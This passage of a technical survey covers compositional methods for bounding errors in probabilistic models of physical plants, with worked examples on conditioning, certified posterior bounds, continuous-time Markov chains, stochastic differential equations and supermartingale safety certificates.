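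$$(0.8,\, 0.2) = \text{good} +_{0.01} \tau \;=_{0.01}\; \text{bad} +_{0.01} \tau = (0.79,\, 0.21).$$

In *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024) brought this kind of reasoning to string diagrams, with funding from ARIA's programme. They prove that their rules for finite kernels are complete, meaning that if two diagrams are at distance $\varepsilon$, one can derive this from the rules. In their diagrams, however, a wire stands for one possible outcome, not for a variable, so fifty two-valued components would need $2^{50}$ wires. Putting two diagrams side by side also treats them as alternative cases, so the error of the pair is the larger of the two errors.

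Di Giorgio and colleagues let each wire carry a bit, so two boxes side by side both run and their errors add. This version fits a plant with two pumps. Its rules are also complete, but proofs may still be long or hard to find. For example, proving that the diagram of a logical formula is at distance 0 from one that always outputs "false" amounts to proving that no assignment satisfies the formula.

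Di Giorgio and colleagues intend their framework for cryptography, where additive errors are very small. If an attacker guesses a random 128-bit key, we can replace the box that compares the guess to the key with one that always outputs "wrong", which adds an error of $2^{-128}$. Even after $10^{12}$ guesses, the total error is only about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. They define two processes as equivalent if the distance between them shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length, and prove that composition preserves this equivalence. The framework can't yet handle pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long one, and they leave conditioning to future work. Reasoning about real ciphers requires both, so the framework is still some way from verifying ARIA's cybersecurity applications.

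The axioms of Markov categories don't include these distances, so they have to be added. According to *Central Limits via Dilated Categories* (2026), Markov categories are good for reasoning about copying and marginalising, but not for numerical questions, such as how fast a sequence of distributions approaches its limit. The additions are also at an early stage. Lobbia and colleagues describe their examples as a proof of concept and leave open how to handle distances that depend on the values a wire carries, such as a Kantorovich distance on a temperature wire.

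Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics, an active ARIA theory project led by Filippo Bonchi at Pisa, works on this area. *Coalgebra* is a general theory of systems that change state while an observer sees only their outputs. According to ARIA, the project should provide techniques for "quantitative bounds on black-box behaviours", which could show that two controllers with different internal states behave almost identically. *A Complete Quantitative Deduction System for the Bisimilarity Distance on Markov Chains* (2017) already gives complete rules for behavioural distances between Markov chains, but it uses ordinary algebraic terms rather than string diagrams. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026) gives complete rules in string diagrams for processes that make choices without probabilities, and presents this as a first step towards probabilistic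 systems.

### How conditioning magnifies errors

Errors no longer simply add once a model contains observations. Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions at total variation distance $e$, and let $B$ be an observation with $P(B) = p$. Then for any event $A$,

$$P(A|B) - Q(A|B) = \frac{P(A \cap B) - Q(A \cap B)}{p} + Q(A|B)\,\frac{Q(B) - P(B)}{p}.$$

Both numerators are at most $e$, so the error after conditioning is at most $2e/p$. With $e = 0.001$ and $p = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2.

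We can remove the factor of 2, because the two terms can't both be at their worst. With $q = Q(A|B)$ and $B \setminus A$ for the part of $B$ outside $A$, the same difference equals

$$\frac{(1-q)\,[P(A \cap B) - Q(A \cap B)] + q\,[Q(B \setminus A) - P(B \setminus A)]}{p}.$$

The numerator is a weighted average of two quantities that are each at most $e$, so the error is at most $e/p$, or 0.1 in the example. This bound is the best possible because the error can reach it. If $P$ gives probability 0.005 to the part of $B$ inside $A$ and 0.005 to the part outside, and $Q$ gives them 0.004 and 0.006, the conditional probability of $A$ given $B$ is 0.5 under $P$ and 0.4 under $Q$.

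After 100 steps with an error of 0.001 each, $e$ is 0.1. Conditioning on an event of probability 0.01 then gives a bound of 10 (or 20 by the simpler argument), which is uninformative because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. In the two-pump model, the probability of seeing that the main pump has stopped is 0.0298, so conditioning on that observation can multiply an error by up to 34. Conditioning on many observations is worse, because $p$ is the probability of all of them together. For ten independent readings with probability 0.1 each, $p$ is $10^{-10}$.

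Conditioning also breaks a rule in the algebra. The original theory of quantitative equations, summarised in *Fixed-Points for Quantitative Equational Logics* (2021), requires every operation to be *non-expansive*, meaning that its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. *Beyond Nonexpansive Operations in Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning* (2022) relaxes this requirement, and *Compact Quantitative Theories of Convex Algebras* (2025) treats non-expansiveness as a set of equations that a theory may include. Conditioning could therefore have its own rule, but that rule would still have to divide by $p$.

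Conditioning increases relative errors much less than absolute errors. Suppose the approximate model gets the probability of every possible run right to within a factor of $r$. A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums of these probabilities, so it is right to within a factor of $r^2$, however unlikely the observation. If each of 100 steps is accurate to within a factor of 1.001, the probability of a whole run is accurate to within a factor of 1.11, and any conditional probability to within 1.23. This would be precise enough to check a probability limit of one in a million. Relative accuracy is hard to obtain, though, because the approximation can't leave out any possible outcome, even a rare one.

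### When errors fade

Long chains need not accumulate errors if the system forgets its past. Let $c$ be the largest total variation distance between any two rows of a kernel. Applying the kernel then shrinks the distance between any two input distributions by at least a factor of $c$. The rows of the toy weather model are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), so $c = 0.4$. If each step adds a new error of at most $e$, the total error is at most

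$$e + ce + c^2e + \cdots = \frac{e}{1-c}.$$

With $e = 0.001$ this is about 0.0017, after a hundred steps or a million.

The same argument works for the Kantorovich distance. If a cooling system halves any difference in temperature every minute, and the model adds 0.1 degrees of error a minute, the total error stays below 0.2 degrees.

However, $c$ is 1 if two states never lead to a common outcome. A permanent fault has this effect. So does a specification about whether the plant has *ever* overheated, because the model then needs a variable that records past overheating and never resets. Contraction therefore helps most with questions about the plant's present state or a short period, and less with the total risk over the plant's lifetime, which is usually what a safety case has to limit.

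### Certified intervals for posteriors

Another approach computes lower and upper bounds for one particular program. The GuBPI tool, introduced in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022), does this by running the program on intervals instead of random numbers.

Suppose we know nothing about the probability $x$ that a backup pump starts, so we draw $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The pump then starts in its only test, which gives each run the weight $x$. We want the probability that $x$ exceeds 1/2. Divide the range of $x$ into four equal intervals, and take the smallest and largest weight in each:

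| Range of $x$ | Lower bound on total weight | Upper bound on total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0.25 × (0 + 0.25) = 0.0625 | 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.1875 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.3125 | 0.25 × (0.75 + 1) = 0.4375 |

The posterior probability is at least 0.3125/(0.3125 + 0.1875) = 0.625 and at most 0.4375/(0.4375 + 0.0625) = 0.875. The true value is 0.75. Eight intervals narrow the range to between 0.6875 and 0.8125. Beutner and colleagues prove that such bounds always contain the true posterior probability and, under mild conditions, converge to it as the intervals shrink.

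GuBPI also handles recursive programs, where the number of random draws has no limit. It follows the recursion to a chosen depth, then uses a type system to find one interval that contains every value the remaining calls could return and another that contains their weights.

One such program models a pedestrian who is lost on a road, up to 3 km from home. They repeatedly walk a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until they get home. Their step counter then shows about 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where they started. Importance sampling and Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo give clearly different answers, and GuBPI's bounds rule out Pyro's answer. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) write in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* that the cause seems to be an undocumented assumption in Pyro that every run makes the same number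 of random draws.

Beutner and colleagues also compared GuBPI with an earlier tool on 18 questions about small programs without observations. GuBPI took between 0.2 and 124 seconds per question, and 14 of its intervals were at most 0.0002 wide. The widest ran from 0.868 to 0.967; the earlier tool's upper bound for that question was above 3. On four questions, the two tools' intervals don't overlap. Unless the tools received different versions of the problem, at least one interval in each pair must be wrong despite the guarantee, which holds only if the code that computes the interval is correct.

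The method doesn't scale to many random draws. With four intervals for each of 20 draws, there are about $10^{12}$ combinations to check. The number of cases grows similarly fast in programs with many branches. Beutner and colleagues recommend GuBPI mainly for testing other inference software on small models.

Composition could help because each call to GuBPI would involve only one component's random draws. Suppose a plant has 50 components with two-valued outputs and no observations, and for every input GuBPI can bound each component's failure probability to within an interval 0.0001 wide. Replacing each probability with the midpoint of its interval gives an error of at most 0.00005 per component, and so at most 0.0025 for the whole diagram. Someone would still have to compute with the simplified diagram.

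### Bounds for loops

Zaiser and colleagues concentrate on loops in discrete programs. In one of their examples, a puzzle by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel, you throw a die until you get a 6, and all the throws turn out to be even. The expected number of throws is then 1.5, because long sequences are much less likely to contain no odd numbers. Most people answer three, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

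Their simpler method follows the loop for a fixed number of rounds and then bounds the total probability of the unfinished runs. A run continues only if the throw shows 2 or 4, so the probability of still being in the loop after ten throws is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 0.000017. Dividing this by 1/4, the probability of observing that all throws are even, gives an error bound of about 0.00007 for any posterior probability. The method always gives some answer, but it can't bound the average number of throws, because the unfinished runs might continue for any number of throws.

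Their other method bounds the whole distribution. It looks for weights that shrink each time round the loop. For the die, guess that the weight of runs still in the loop after $n$ throws is at most a multiple of $\beta^n$. One more throw keeps a third of the weight and moves it from $n$ to $n+1$, which turns $\beta^n$ into

$$\frac13\,\beta^{n-1} = \frac{1}{3\beta}\,\beta^n.$$

If $\beta = 1/2$, every round multiplies the weights by 2/3. The sum over all rounds is then at most $1 + 2/3 + (2/3)^2 + \cdots = 3$ times the original guess, or $3 \times (1/2)^n$. This limit falls fast enough as $n$ grows to bound the average.

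Their tool, Diabolo, finds such weights automatically by solving a set of polynomial inequalities. It uses a fast numerical solver, which can make rounding errors, and then checks the solution with exact fractions, so the bound doesn't depend on the solver being accurate.

Diabolo found bounds of this kind for 37 of 43 benchmark programs, each within 3 seconds. For five of the others no such bound exists, and one ran out of time. Getting tight bounds takes longer, because Diabolo first has to follow the loop for many rounds:

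| Program | True average | Certified interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossel's die | 1.5 | 1.499 to 1.501 | 0.15 s |
| Collecting five different coupons | 11.41 | 11.41 to 11.56 | 48 s |
| Random search | 20 | 19.98 to 26.79 | 2.3 s |
| Random walk, one dimension | 2 | 1.999 to 2.542 | 1.5 s |
| Random walk, two dimensions | Unknown | 7.394 to 100.4 | 80 s |
| Random walk, three dimensions | Unknown | 9.443 to 685,000 | 290 s |

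As the random walks show, the bounds can quickly become useless as a model gains variables. But Diabolo can bound some very small numbers well. For a protocol that resends lost messages, it took 0.6 seconds to bound an average of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ to within a factor of three. Plain sampling would need billions of runs to produce the event even once. Safety specifications need this kind of bound, but Diabolo accepts only whole-number variables and can't multiply two of them.

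### Making continuous quantities discrete

Dice and Diabolo need discrete variables, so we have to discretise a model with temperatures first. Sometimes this causes no error. Suppose a program draws $x$ from a standard normal distribution and only compares it with 0.1, 0.8 and 2. All values in the same interval give the same comparison results, so we can replace $x$ by the number of its interval, with probabilities of 0.5398, 0.2483, 0.1891 and 0.0228.

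*Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs* (Wu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) presents SLICE, a system that automates this. SLICE gives each number a type that lists the thresholds it is compared with. Type inference carries this list back through any functions, lists and branches to the place where the program draws the number. Wu and colleagues prove that the discrete program gives the same probabilities as the original for yes-or-no questions. They then pass it to Dice or another exact solver.

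In one example from Wu and colleagues, a program picks four random intervals, draws points until a random stopping time, and checks whether every interval contains at least one point. The number of points is unlimited, but the discretised program has finitely many states, and the solver finds that the probability of every interval containing a point is 0.034474. They say no earlier exact system could handle programs that combine continuous draws, functions as values and unbounded recursion.

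SLICE doesn't allow arithmetic on continuous values or comparisons between two of them. It allows a thermostat model that compares a reading with a fixed threshold, but not a model in which tomorrow's temperature is today's plus some noise. Most physical models need arithmetic on continuous values, and discretising them causes an error that someone has to bound.

The additive rule gives one bound. Suppose a temperature changes at each step by an amount that depends smoothly on its current value, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Moving the mean of such a distribution by $\delta$ degrees changes it by at most $0.4\delta$ in total variation. If the next mean is never more sensitive than the current temperature, rounding that temperature to a grid with spacing $h$ causes an error of at most $0.2h$ per step, or $20h$ over 100 steps. The table shows how many grid points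 this requires for a range of 100 degrees, ignoring temperatures outside it:

| Permitted total error | Grid spacing in degrees | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 200,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 2 billion |

The real error is probably much smaller than the additive bound, which doesn't account for rounding up and rounding down partly canceling. If the inference algorithm needs a table over two such temperatures, the number of entries is the square of the number of levels, which is 40 billion even for the looser error limit.

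## Randomness in continuous time

The temperature model above moves in steps, but real temperatures change continuously, so the modeller has to choose how long a step lasts. If the step is long, the model can miss a temperature that crosses its limit and returns between steps. Suppose a temperature starts 2 degrees below its limit and follows *Brownian motion*, a random path whose change over $t$ hours has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $t$. The probability that it is above the limit after one hour is 0.023. The probability that it crosses the limit at some point during the hour is exactly twice that, 0.046, because a path that reaches the limit is equally likely to finish above or below it. Checking once a minute detects a crossing with probability about 0.038, which is still too low.

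Short time steps require more computation, and their errors add up. Components also run at different speeds, so an electrical relay might need steps of a millisecond and a water tank steps of an hour. We can't always convert a model from one step length to another. For example, a kernel that swaps two states every hour has no half-hour version. Running that version twice would have to give the hourly kernel, whose matrix has determinant −1, but the square of any real matrix has a determinant of at least zero.

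### Rates instead of steps

A *continuous-time Markov chain* avoids the choice by recording how fast each change happens. Take a machine that fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour and that technicians repair at a rate of 0.5 per hour. With "working" as the first state and "failed" as the second, its *rate matrix*, or generator, is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries off the diagonal are the rates, and the diagonal entries make each row sum to zero. Over a very short time $h$, the machine's kernel is roughly $I + hQ$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. To get the kernel for a longer time $t$, we compose $n$ short ones and let $n$ grow:

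$$P_t = \lim_{n\to\infty}\left(I + \tfrac{t}{n}Q\right)^n = \exp(tQ) = I + tQ + \tfrac{t^2}{2}Q^2 + \cdots$$

For this machine $Q^2 = -0.51\,Q$, so the series simplifies to

$$P_t = I + \frac{1 - e^{-0.51t}}{0.51}\,Q.$$

A machine that works now is down an hour later with probability 0.0078. This is less than 0.01 because the machine may fail and be repaired within the hour. In the long run, it works with probability 0.5/0.51, or about 0.980, whatever state it started in. Engineers call this probability the machine's *availability*.

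The kernels obey the law $P_{s+t} = P_s P_t$, so running the machine for $s$ hours and then for $t$ more is the same as running it for $s+t$ hours. Multiplying $P_1$ by itself gives a probability of 0.0125 that a working machine is down after two hours, which agrees with the formula for $P_2$. Each $P_t$ is an ordinary Markov kernel, and the law uses ordinary sequential composition, but a discrete-time framework lacks the full family of kernels, one for every length of time.

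### Machines that run side by side

Suppose two machines with rate matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ run independently. Over a short time $h$, their joint kernel is

$$(I + hQ_1)\otimes(I + hQ_2) = I + h\,(Q_1\otimes I + I\otimes Q_2) + h^2\, Q_1\otimes Q_2.$$

The last term becomes negligible as $h$ shrinks, because independent machines almost never change at the same instant. The generators of independent parts therefore add, giving the joint rate matrix $Q_1\otimes I + I\otimes Q_2$.

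This rule fails when the machines are coupled. Suppose both machines are like the one above, and power outages stop both at once at a rate of 0.001 per hour. Technicians then repair each machine separately. If $F$ is the kernel that sends either state to "failed", the outages add the term $0.001\,(F\otimes F - I\otimes I)$, which we can't write as a term for one machine plus a term for the other. Giving each machine its own outages, the same mistake as in the two-pump example, would put both machines down 0.046% of the time, when the true figure is 0.14%. A single repair crew also couples the machines, because it can repair only one at a time.

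The formula for the joint rate matrix stays short however many machines there are, but $n$ machines have $2^n$ joint states, or about a billion for 30. If the machines are identical and only the number working matters, these can be merged into $n+1$ states. Di Lavore, Forster and Román (2026), in *Graded Monad Coalgebras for Continuous-Time Transition Systems*, prove that this merging is sound for two repairable components, where it reduces four states to three. Their theory, which ARIA's programme partly funded, takes the law $P_{s+t} = P_s P_t$ as an axiom. They start from the kernels and leave a categorical account of how rates determine them to future work.

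### Stochastic differential equations

Temperatures need a continuous range of states. A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) describes how such a quantity drifts and how much noise disturbs it. A simple model of a cooled tank is

$$dX = -0.5\,(X - 40)\,dt + 2\,dW,$$

where $X$ is the temperature in degrees, $t$ is in hours and $W$ is Brownian motion. The first term pulls the temperature back towards 40, and the second adds noise. In the long run $X$ has a normal distribution with mean 40 and variance $2^2/(2\times 0.5) = 4$. The kernels obey the same composition law as before. In place of a rate matrix there is an operator

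$$Lf(x) = -0.5\,(x-40)\,f'(x) + 2f''(x),$$

which gives the rate at which the average of a smooth function $f$ of the temperature changes.

Most SDEs have no exact solution, so people simulate them, usually with the *Euler–Maruyama* method. It chooses a step $h$ and repeats

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - 0.5\,(X_k - 40)\,h + 2\sqrt{h}\,Z_k,$$

where each $Z_k$ is an independent standard normal number. Under standard smoothness conditions, the typical gap between the simulated path and the true path is proportional to $\sqrt h$ (or to $h$ if, as here, the strength of the noise is constant). The error in the average of a smooth function is proportional to $h$.

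These rates can be misleading for safety because they leave out the constants. In the tank example, the simulated variance settles at $4/(1 - h/4)$ instead of 4, which changes the probability of a very high temperature much more than it changes the spread:

| Step | Long-run standard deviation | Probability of being above 48 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.31 | 0.000266 |
| 0.1 hours | 2.03 | 0.000039 |
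| 0.01 hours | 2.00 | 0.000032 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.000032 |

With hourly steps the standard deviation is only 15% too high, but the probability of overheating is eight times too high. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, but other models could underestimate it, and a modeller without an exact solution to compare against might not notice.

### Gluing states together

*A Compositional Framework for Markov Processes* (Baez, Fong and Pollard, 2015) is the oldest categorical proposal for continuous-time chains. It defines an *open Markov process* as a chain in which some states are inputs or outputs, where probability can enter or leave. To join two processes, one identifies the outputs of the first with the inputs of the second. Since the total probability is no longer fixed at 1, the paper calls the amounts at the states *populations*.

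*Open Markov processes* (2016) uses diffusion through membranes as an example. Let $a$ and $c$ be the populations on either side of a membrane and $b$ the population inside it, with all rates equal to 1. In a steady state $b = (a+c)/2$, so the flow across is $a - b = (a-c)/2$. If a second membrane leads from $c$ to $e$, the flows must match, which gives $c = (a+e)/2$ and a total flow of $(a-e)/4$. The membranes behave like two equal resistors in series. Baez and colleagues use the term *black-boxing* for turning each process into a linear relation between the populations and flows at its terminals. Composing these relations gives the relation for the whole process.

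Their original theorem requires *detailed balance*, meaning that in equilibrium the flow between any two states is equal in both directions. A machine that wears out, breaks and returns from repair as new violates this condition because it cycles through its states in one direction. *A Compositional Framework for Reaction Networks* (2017) removes the restriction, and *Coarse-Graining Open Markov Processes* (2017) shows that black-boxing is compatible with merging states.

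Even so, the framework doesn't suit a plant with many machines, because it is designed for a population moving between places. Putting ten two-state machines side by side gives 20 states in this setting, but expressing that an outage stops several machines at once requires 1,024 joint states. Black-boxing also keeps only the steady state, whereas a safety case usually depends on whether harm will happen within a given period.

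*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) joins *Markov decision processes*, chains in which a controller chooses actions, in a similar way. Its algorithm computes the best expected reward of the whole from its parts, and the paper reports performance advantages in experiments. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to goals that the system must reach again and again. But this work composes processes in sequence, with one starting where another ends, and treats components running in parallel as a separate problem.

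### Systems and the maps between them

The theory of composition is much more developed for differential equations without noise. *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (Vagner, Spivak and Lerman, 2014) showed how to connect such equations with wiring diagrams, using tanks joined by pipes as an example. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) composes both differential equations and Petri nets by gluing them at shared parts.

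*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), which ARIA funded, offers a common framework for these styles. One system can set another's inputs, share a part with it, or share a variable with it, as two power grids share the flow through a line. The framework also includes *maps* between systems, such as from a detailed pump model to a simplified one. It represents connections and maps as the two kinds of arrow in a *double category*, whose rules ensure that they are compatible. If every component of a detailed plant model has a map to a simpler version, and the maps agree where the components meet, then the whole model has a map to the simplified plant model.

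This is close to what ARIA means by a safe simplification, and the main idea comes from category theory. Libkind and Myers also want to treat some safety arguments as maps, which could give general rules for assume-guarantee reasoning, but they leave this to later papers. They list constructions for ordinary differential equations, Petri nets and partially observable Markov decision processes, but not for stochastic differential equations.

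### Composing equations with noise

To make an SDE open, we let its drift depend on an input $u$:

$$dX = f(X, u)\,dt + \sigma(X)\,dW.$$

The input can be another system's state, so two tanks can exchange heat. *Compositional Construction of Finite State Abstractions for Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) builds networks this way, but assumes that the noise in each system does not depend on the states of the others.

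A diagram of open SDEs has to show where the noise comes from as well as how the inputs are wired. Suppose two tanks both follow the cooling equation and the noise comes from the weather. If the same weather affects both, their temperatures eventually coincide, and the probability that both are above 44 degrees is 0.023. If each has its own independent weather, the probability is 0.0005. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (2022) has a suitable definition, in which the source of randomness is a separate system and the component is a deterministic system driven by it, so two components could use the same source. The definition specifies what the model means but doesn't provide a way to compute with it.

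Shared variables are harder to handle. Suppose one grid's model gives the boundary voltage as $100 - 2i$ plus noise, where $i$ is the current, and the other's gives it as $90 + 3i$ plus separate noise. Neither model determines the current alone, but together they give $i = (10 + e_1 - e_2)/5$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the noises. If each model instead gave its own independent, continuous distribution for the voltage, joining them would mean conditioning on the two values being equal, which has probability zero. *LTI Stochastic Processes* (2017) therefore joins processes only under a condition called complementarity, which roughly ensures that the two models don't assign conflicting probabilities. ARIA's language would need to check something similar whenever a user connects two noisy systems at a shared boundary.

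### Distances without steps

Replacing a component by a simpler one requires a way to measure the difference. Behavioural distances for discrete-time systems compare what happens at the next step, but Brownian motion has no next step. Chen, Clerc and Panangaden (2025), in *A behavioural pseudometric for continuous-time Markov processes*, compare all times instead. They start with the difference $m$ between what an observer sees in states $x$ and $y$, and then replace it with

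$$\sup_{t \ge 0}\; c^t\, W_m\big(P_t(x), P_t(y)\big),$$

where $W_m$ is the Kantorovich distance based on $m$, and $c$ is a number below 1 that gives later differences less weight. Repeating this gives larger and larger distances, whose limit is the behavioural distance.

The definition covers diffusion and jumps, but the distance is hard to compute. For Brownian motion that stops on reaching 0 or 1 and whose position is visible, the distance between starting at 0 and starting at $x$ is $x$. Chen and colleagues say the distance between two arbitrary starting points is difficult to find, even in this one-dimensional example. The discounting also suits short-term questions better than questions about risk over a plant's lifetime.

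### Proofs about jumps and hybrid systems

Another approach is to prove facts about the continuous model directly. Imada and Hsu (2026), in *A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes*, write Brownian motion as a loop that moves $x$ up or down by $\sqrt{dt}$ with equal probability in each step of length $dt$. The average of $x^2$ then grows by exactly $dt$ each time:

$$\tfrac12\big(x+\sqrt{dt}\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(x-\sqrt{dt}\big)^2 = x^2 + dt.$$

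So the average of $x^2$ equals the elapsed time, whatever the step size. A rule called Transfer extends this conclusion to the limit as $dt$ goes to zero. Imada and Hsu identify a broad class of statements for which this is valid, and prove 21 properties of ten processes. For example, a particle that starts at 0 takes $D^2$ seconds on average to get a distance $D$ away. If a program has more than one limit, the proofs cover all of them. To guarantee that a limit exists, the language restricts how continuous variables change, and an update can't multiply two of them.

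Neves, Proença and Souza (2025) study hybrid systems, such as a room whose thermostat switches the heater on and off, in *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation*. They give a compositional semantics to programs that alternate between differential equations and random draws, and prove that it agrees with the rules their interpreter follows. They argue that discretising such programs doesn't work in general because finding a suitable step can be as hard as solving the continuous problem, especially for systems that can switch infinitely often in a finite time.

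One of their examples is a car that follows another and must not hit it. Every second, its controller lets it accelerate only if it could still brake in time. If the leader's acceleration varies within known limits, the controller can assume the worst case and stay safe. If the time between decisions is random with no upper limit, there is no worst case to plan for, and the cars occasionally collide in simulations. The language has no Brownian noise, so all its randomness comes from draws at separate moments. *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic* (2021) handles programs that contain SDEs. Much of the work in that paper is showing that every program and formula is measurable.

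### What engineers use now

Engineers who need a probability from a finite chain can use a *probabilistic model checker*, such as PRISM or Storm. The user describes each component as a module with its transitions and rates, and the tool builds the joint chain and checks a specification. Modules can share events, so a single outage can stop two machines. These tools use a method called *uniformisation* to handle continuous time. Choose a number $q$ at least as large as every rate at which the chain leaves a state, and let $R = I + Q/q$. Then

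$$P_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qt}\,\frac{(qt)^k}{k!}\,R^k.$$

This describes a clock that ticks at random, $q$ times an hour on average, and the discrete kernel $R$ acts at each tick. For the repairable machine we can take $q = 0.5$, which gives an average of five ticks over ten hours. Stopping the sum after $k = 20$ then leaves out a total probability below $10^{-7}$. For a finite chain, the error bound is therefore known in advance, and the serious obstacle is still the number of states, not continuous time. PRISM eases this problem with decision diagrams, as Dice does, but not always by enough.

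For SDEs and hybrid systems the tools are more limited. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe 17 tools and frameworks in an annual friendly competition. Many of them divide the state space into cells and bound the probability of moving from one cell to another, which turns the system into a finite chain with intervals for probabilities. Eight of the 12 benchmarks run in discrete time. Most are small:

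| Benchmark | Continuous variables | Discrete states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | None listed | Discrete |
| Heated tank | 2 | 576 | Continuous |
| Building automation | 7 | 5 | Discrete |
| Water sewage | 11 | 35 | Continuous |
| Chain of integrators | 50 | None listed | Discrete |

The 50-variable benchmark is unusually simple, with linear dynamics and fixed noise. Dividing each of just seven variables into 100 levels would already give $10^{14}$ cells. Tools are also hard to compare because some could previously run only on different benchmarks. The organisers have therefore added simplified benchmarks that more tools can handle. Abate and colleagues single out rarely reached unsafe states, such as a mid-air collision, as particularly challenging, and safety specifications are mostly about such states.

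### Coverage of ARIA's list

ARIA's 2024 call asked for many of these systems in one language. The table shows how far compositional semantics has got with each, whether or not it uses category theory:

| System | Compositional semantics? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Petri nets | Yes, by gluing | Combining random timing with continuous quantities |
| Ordinary differential equations | Yes, by wiring or gluing | Guaranteed bounds on numerical error |
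| Discrete-time Markov chains and decision processes | Yes | Number of joint states |
| Continuous-time Markov chains | Yes, in model checkers; partly in category theory | A categorical account of coupled machines over a limited period |
| Stochastic differential equations | Partly | Shared noise, shared variables and computation |
| Jump-diffusions and stochastic hybrid systems | Partly, mostly for steps in sequence | Components that run at the same time |
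| Partial differential equations with noise | No worked example among the proposals above | Almost everything |

An older line of work could help with hybrid systems. *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets* (2010) relates general stochastic hybrid systems to SDEs and to a kind of Petri net whose tokens carry continuously changing values. A modeller can build a system from parts as a Petri net and analyse it in either of the other forms. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a funding proposal, aims to give these nets a categorical theory and a model checker. If that worked, it would fill one of the largest gaps in the table.

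## Safety certificates that avoid computing the full distribution

A specification often limits a single number, the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state. A *certificate* is a mathematical object that proves the system meets this limit and is easier to check than to find. With a certificate, there is no need to calculate how likely all the other states are. For a system that changes at random, the usual certificate is a function $V$ that gives each state a danger score. Checking $V$ involves only one step of the system at a time, so it doesn't require a joint distribution, and no error builds up over a long run.

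### Ville's inequality

The score has to meet three conditions:

- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state $x$, the average score after one step is no higher than the present score: $\mathbb{E}[V(X_{n+1}) \mid X_n = x] \le V(x)$.

A sequence of non-negative scores that never rises on average is a *nonnegative supermartingale*. A gambler's money in an unfair casino is one, if the gambler can't borrow. In 1939 Jean Ville proved an inequality for such sequences. For a system that starts in state $x_0$, it gives

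$$P(\text{the system ever reaches an unsafe state}) \le V(x_0).$$

*SCARCE* (2026) gives the full proof. If each run is frozen when it first reaches an unsafe state, its score stays constant from then on, so the average score after $N$ steps is still at most $V(x_0)$. Frozen runs have scores of at least 1 and the others have scores of at least 0, so the average is at least the probability that a run has reached an unsafe state by step $N$. That probability is therefore at most $V(x_0)$ for every $N$.

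Markov's inequality gives the same bound for one moment chosen in advance. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality is strictly stronger, because it covers all moments at once. Control engineers call a function like $V$ a *barrier certificate*. In continuous time, the average rate of change of $V$ must never be positive.

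### A tank that tends to cool

Let $x$ be a tank's temperature in degrees above normal. Each minute it rises by one degree with probability 0.3 and falls by one degree with probability 0.7, and it is unsafe at 10 or above. Try $V(x) = (7/3)^{x-10}$, which is positive everywhere and equals 1 at $x = 10$. One step up multiplies $V$ by 7/3 and one step down multiplies it by 3/7, so the average after one step is

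$$0.3 \times \tfrac73 V(x) + 0.7 \times \tfrac37 V(x) = 0.7\,V(x) + 0.3\,V(x) = V(x).$$

The condition holds with equality at every temperature, so a tank that starts at 0 reaches 10 with probability at most $(3/7)^{10}$, or about 0.0002. This one line of algebra covers infinitely many states and unlimited time. In this example, the bound equals the true probability.

A real tank doesn't cool forever, so suppose it stays at 0 whenever it would have fallen below 0. The average score after a step from 0 is then $0.7\,V(0) + 0.7\,V(0) = 1.4\,V(0)$. The condition fails at this one temperature, and that is enough to invalidate the whole guarantee. The tank is certain to reach 10 eventually, and takes about 20,900 minutes, or two weeks, on average.

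A guarantee for a limited period is still possible. If the average score rises by at most $c$ per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most $V(x_0) + cT$. Here $c = 0.4\,V(0)$, or about 0.00008, so the chance of overheating in the first hour is at most about 0.5%.

### How neural networks find certificates

People can guess $V$ for a simple random walk, but not for most real systems. One way to automate the search is to train a neural network to be $V$ and then prove that it meets the conditions. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, did this for systems without randomness. Their certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else and falling along every path. If a system has one, it settles down. The search is a loop:

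1. Train the network until it meets the conditions at a sample of points.
2. Ask a solver to find any point in the whole region where the conditions fail. The solver either returns such a point or proves that there is none.
3. If the solver returns a point, add it and some neighbours to the sample, and train again.

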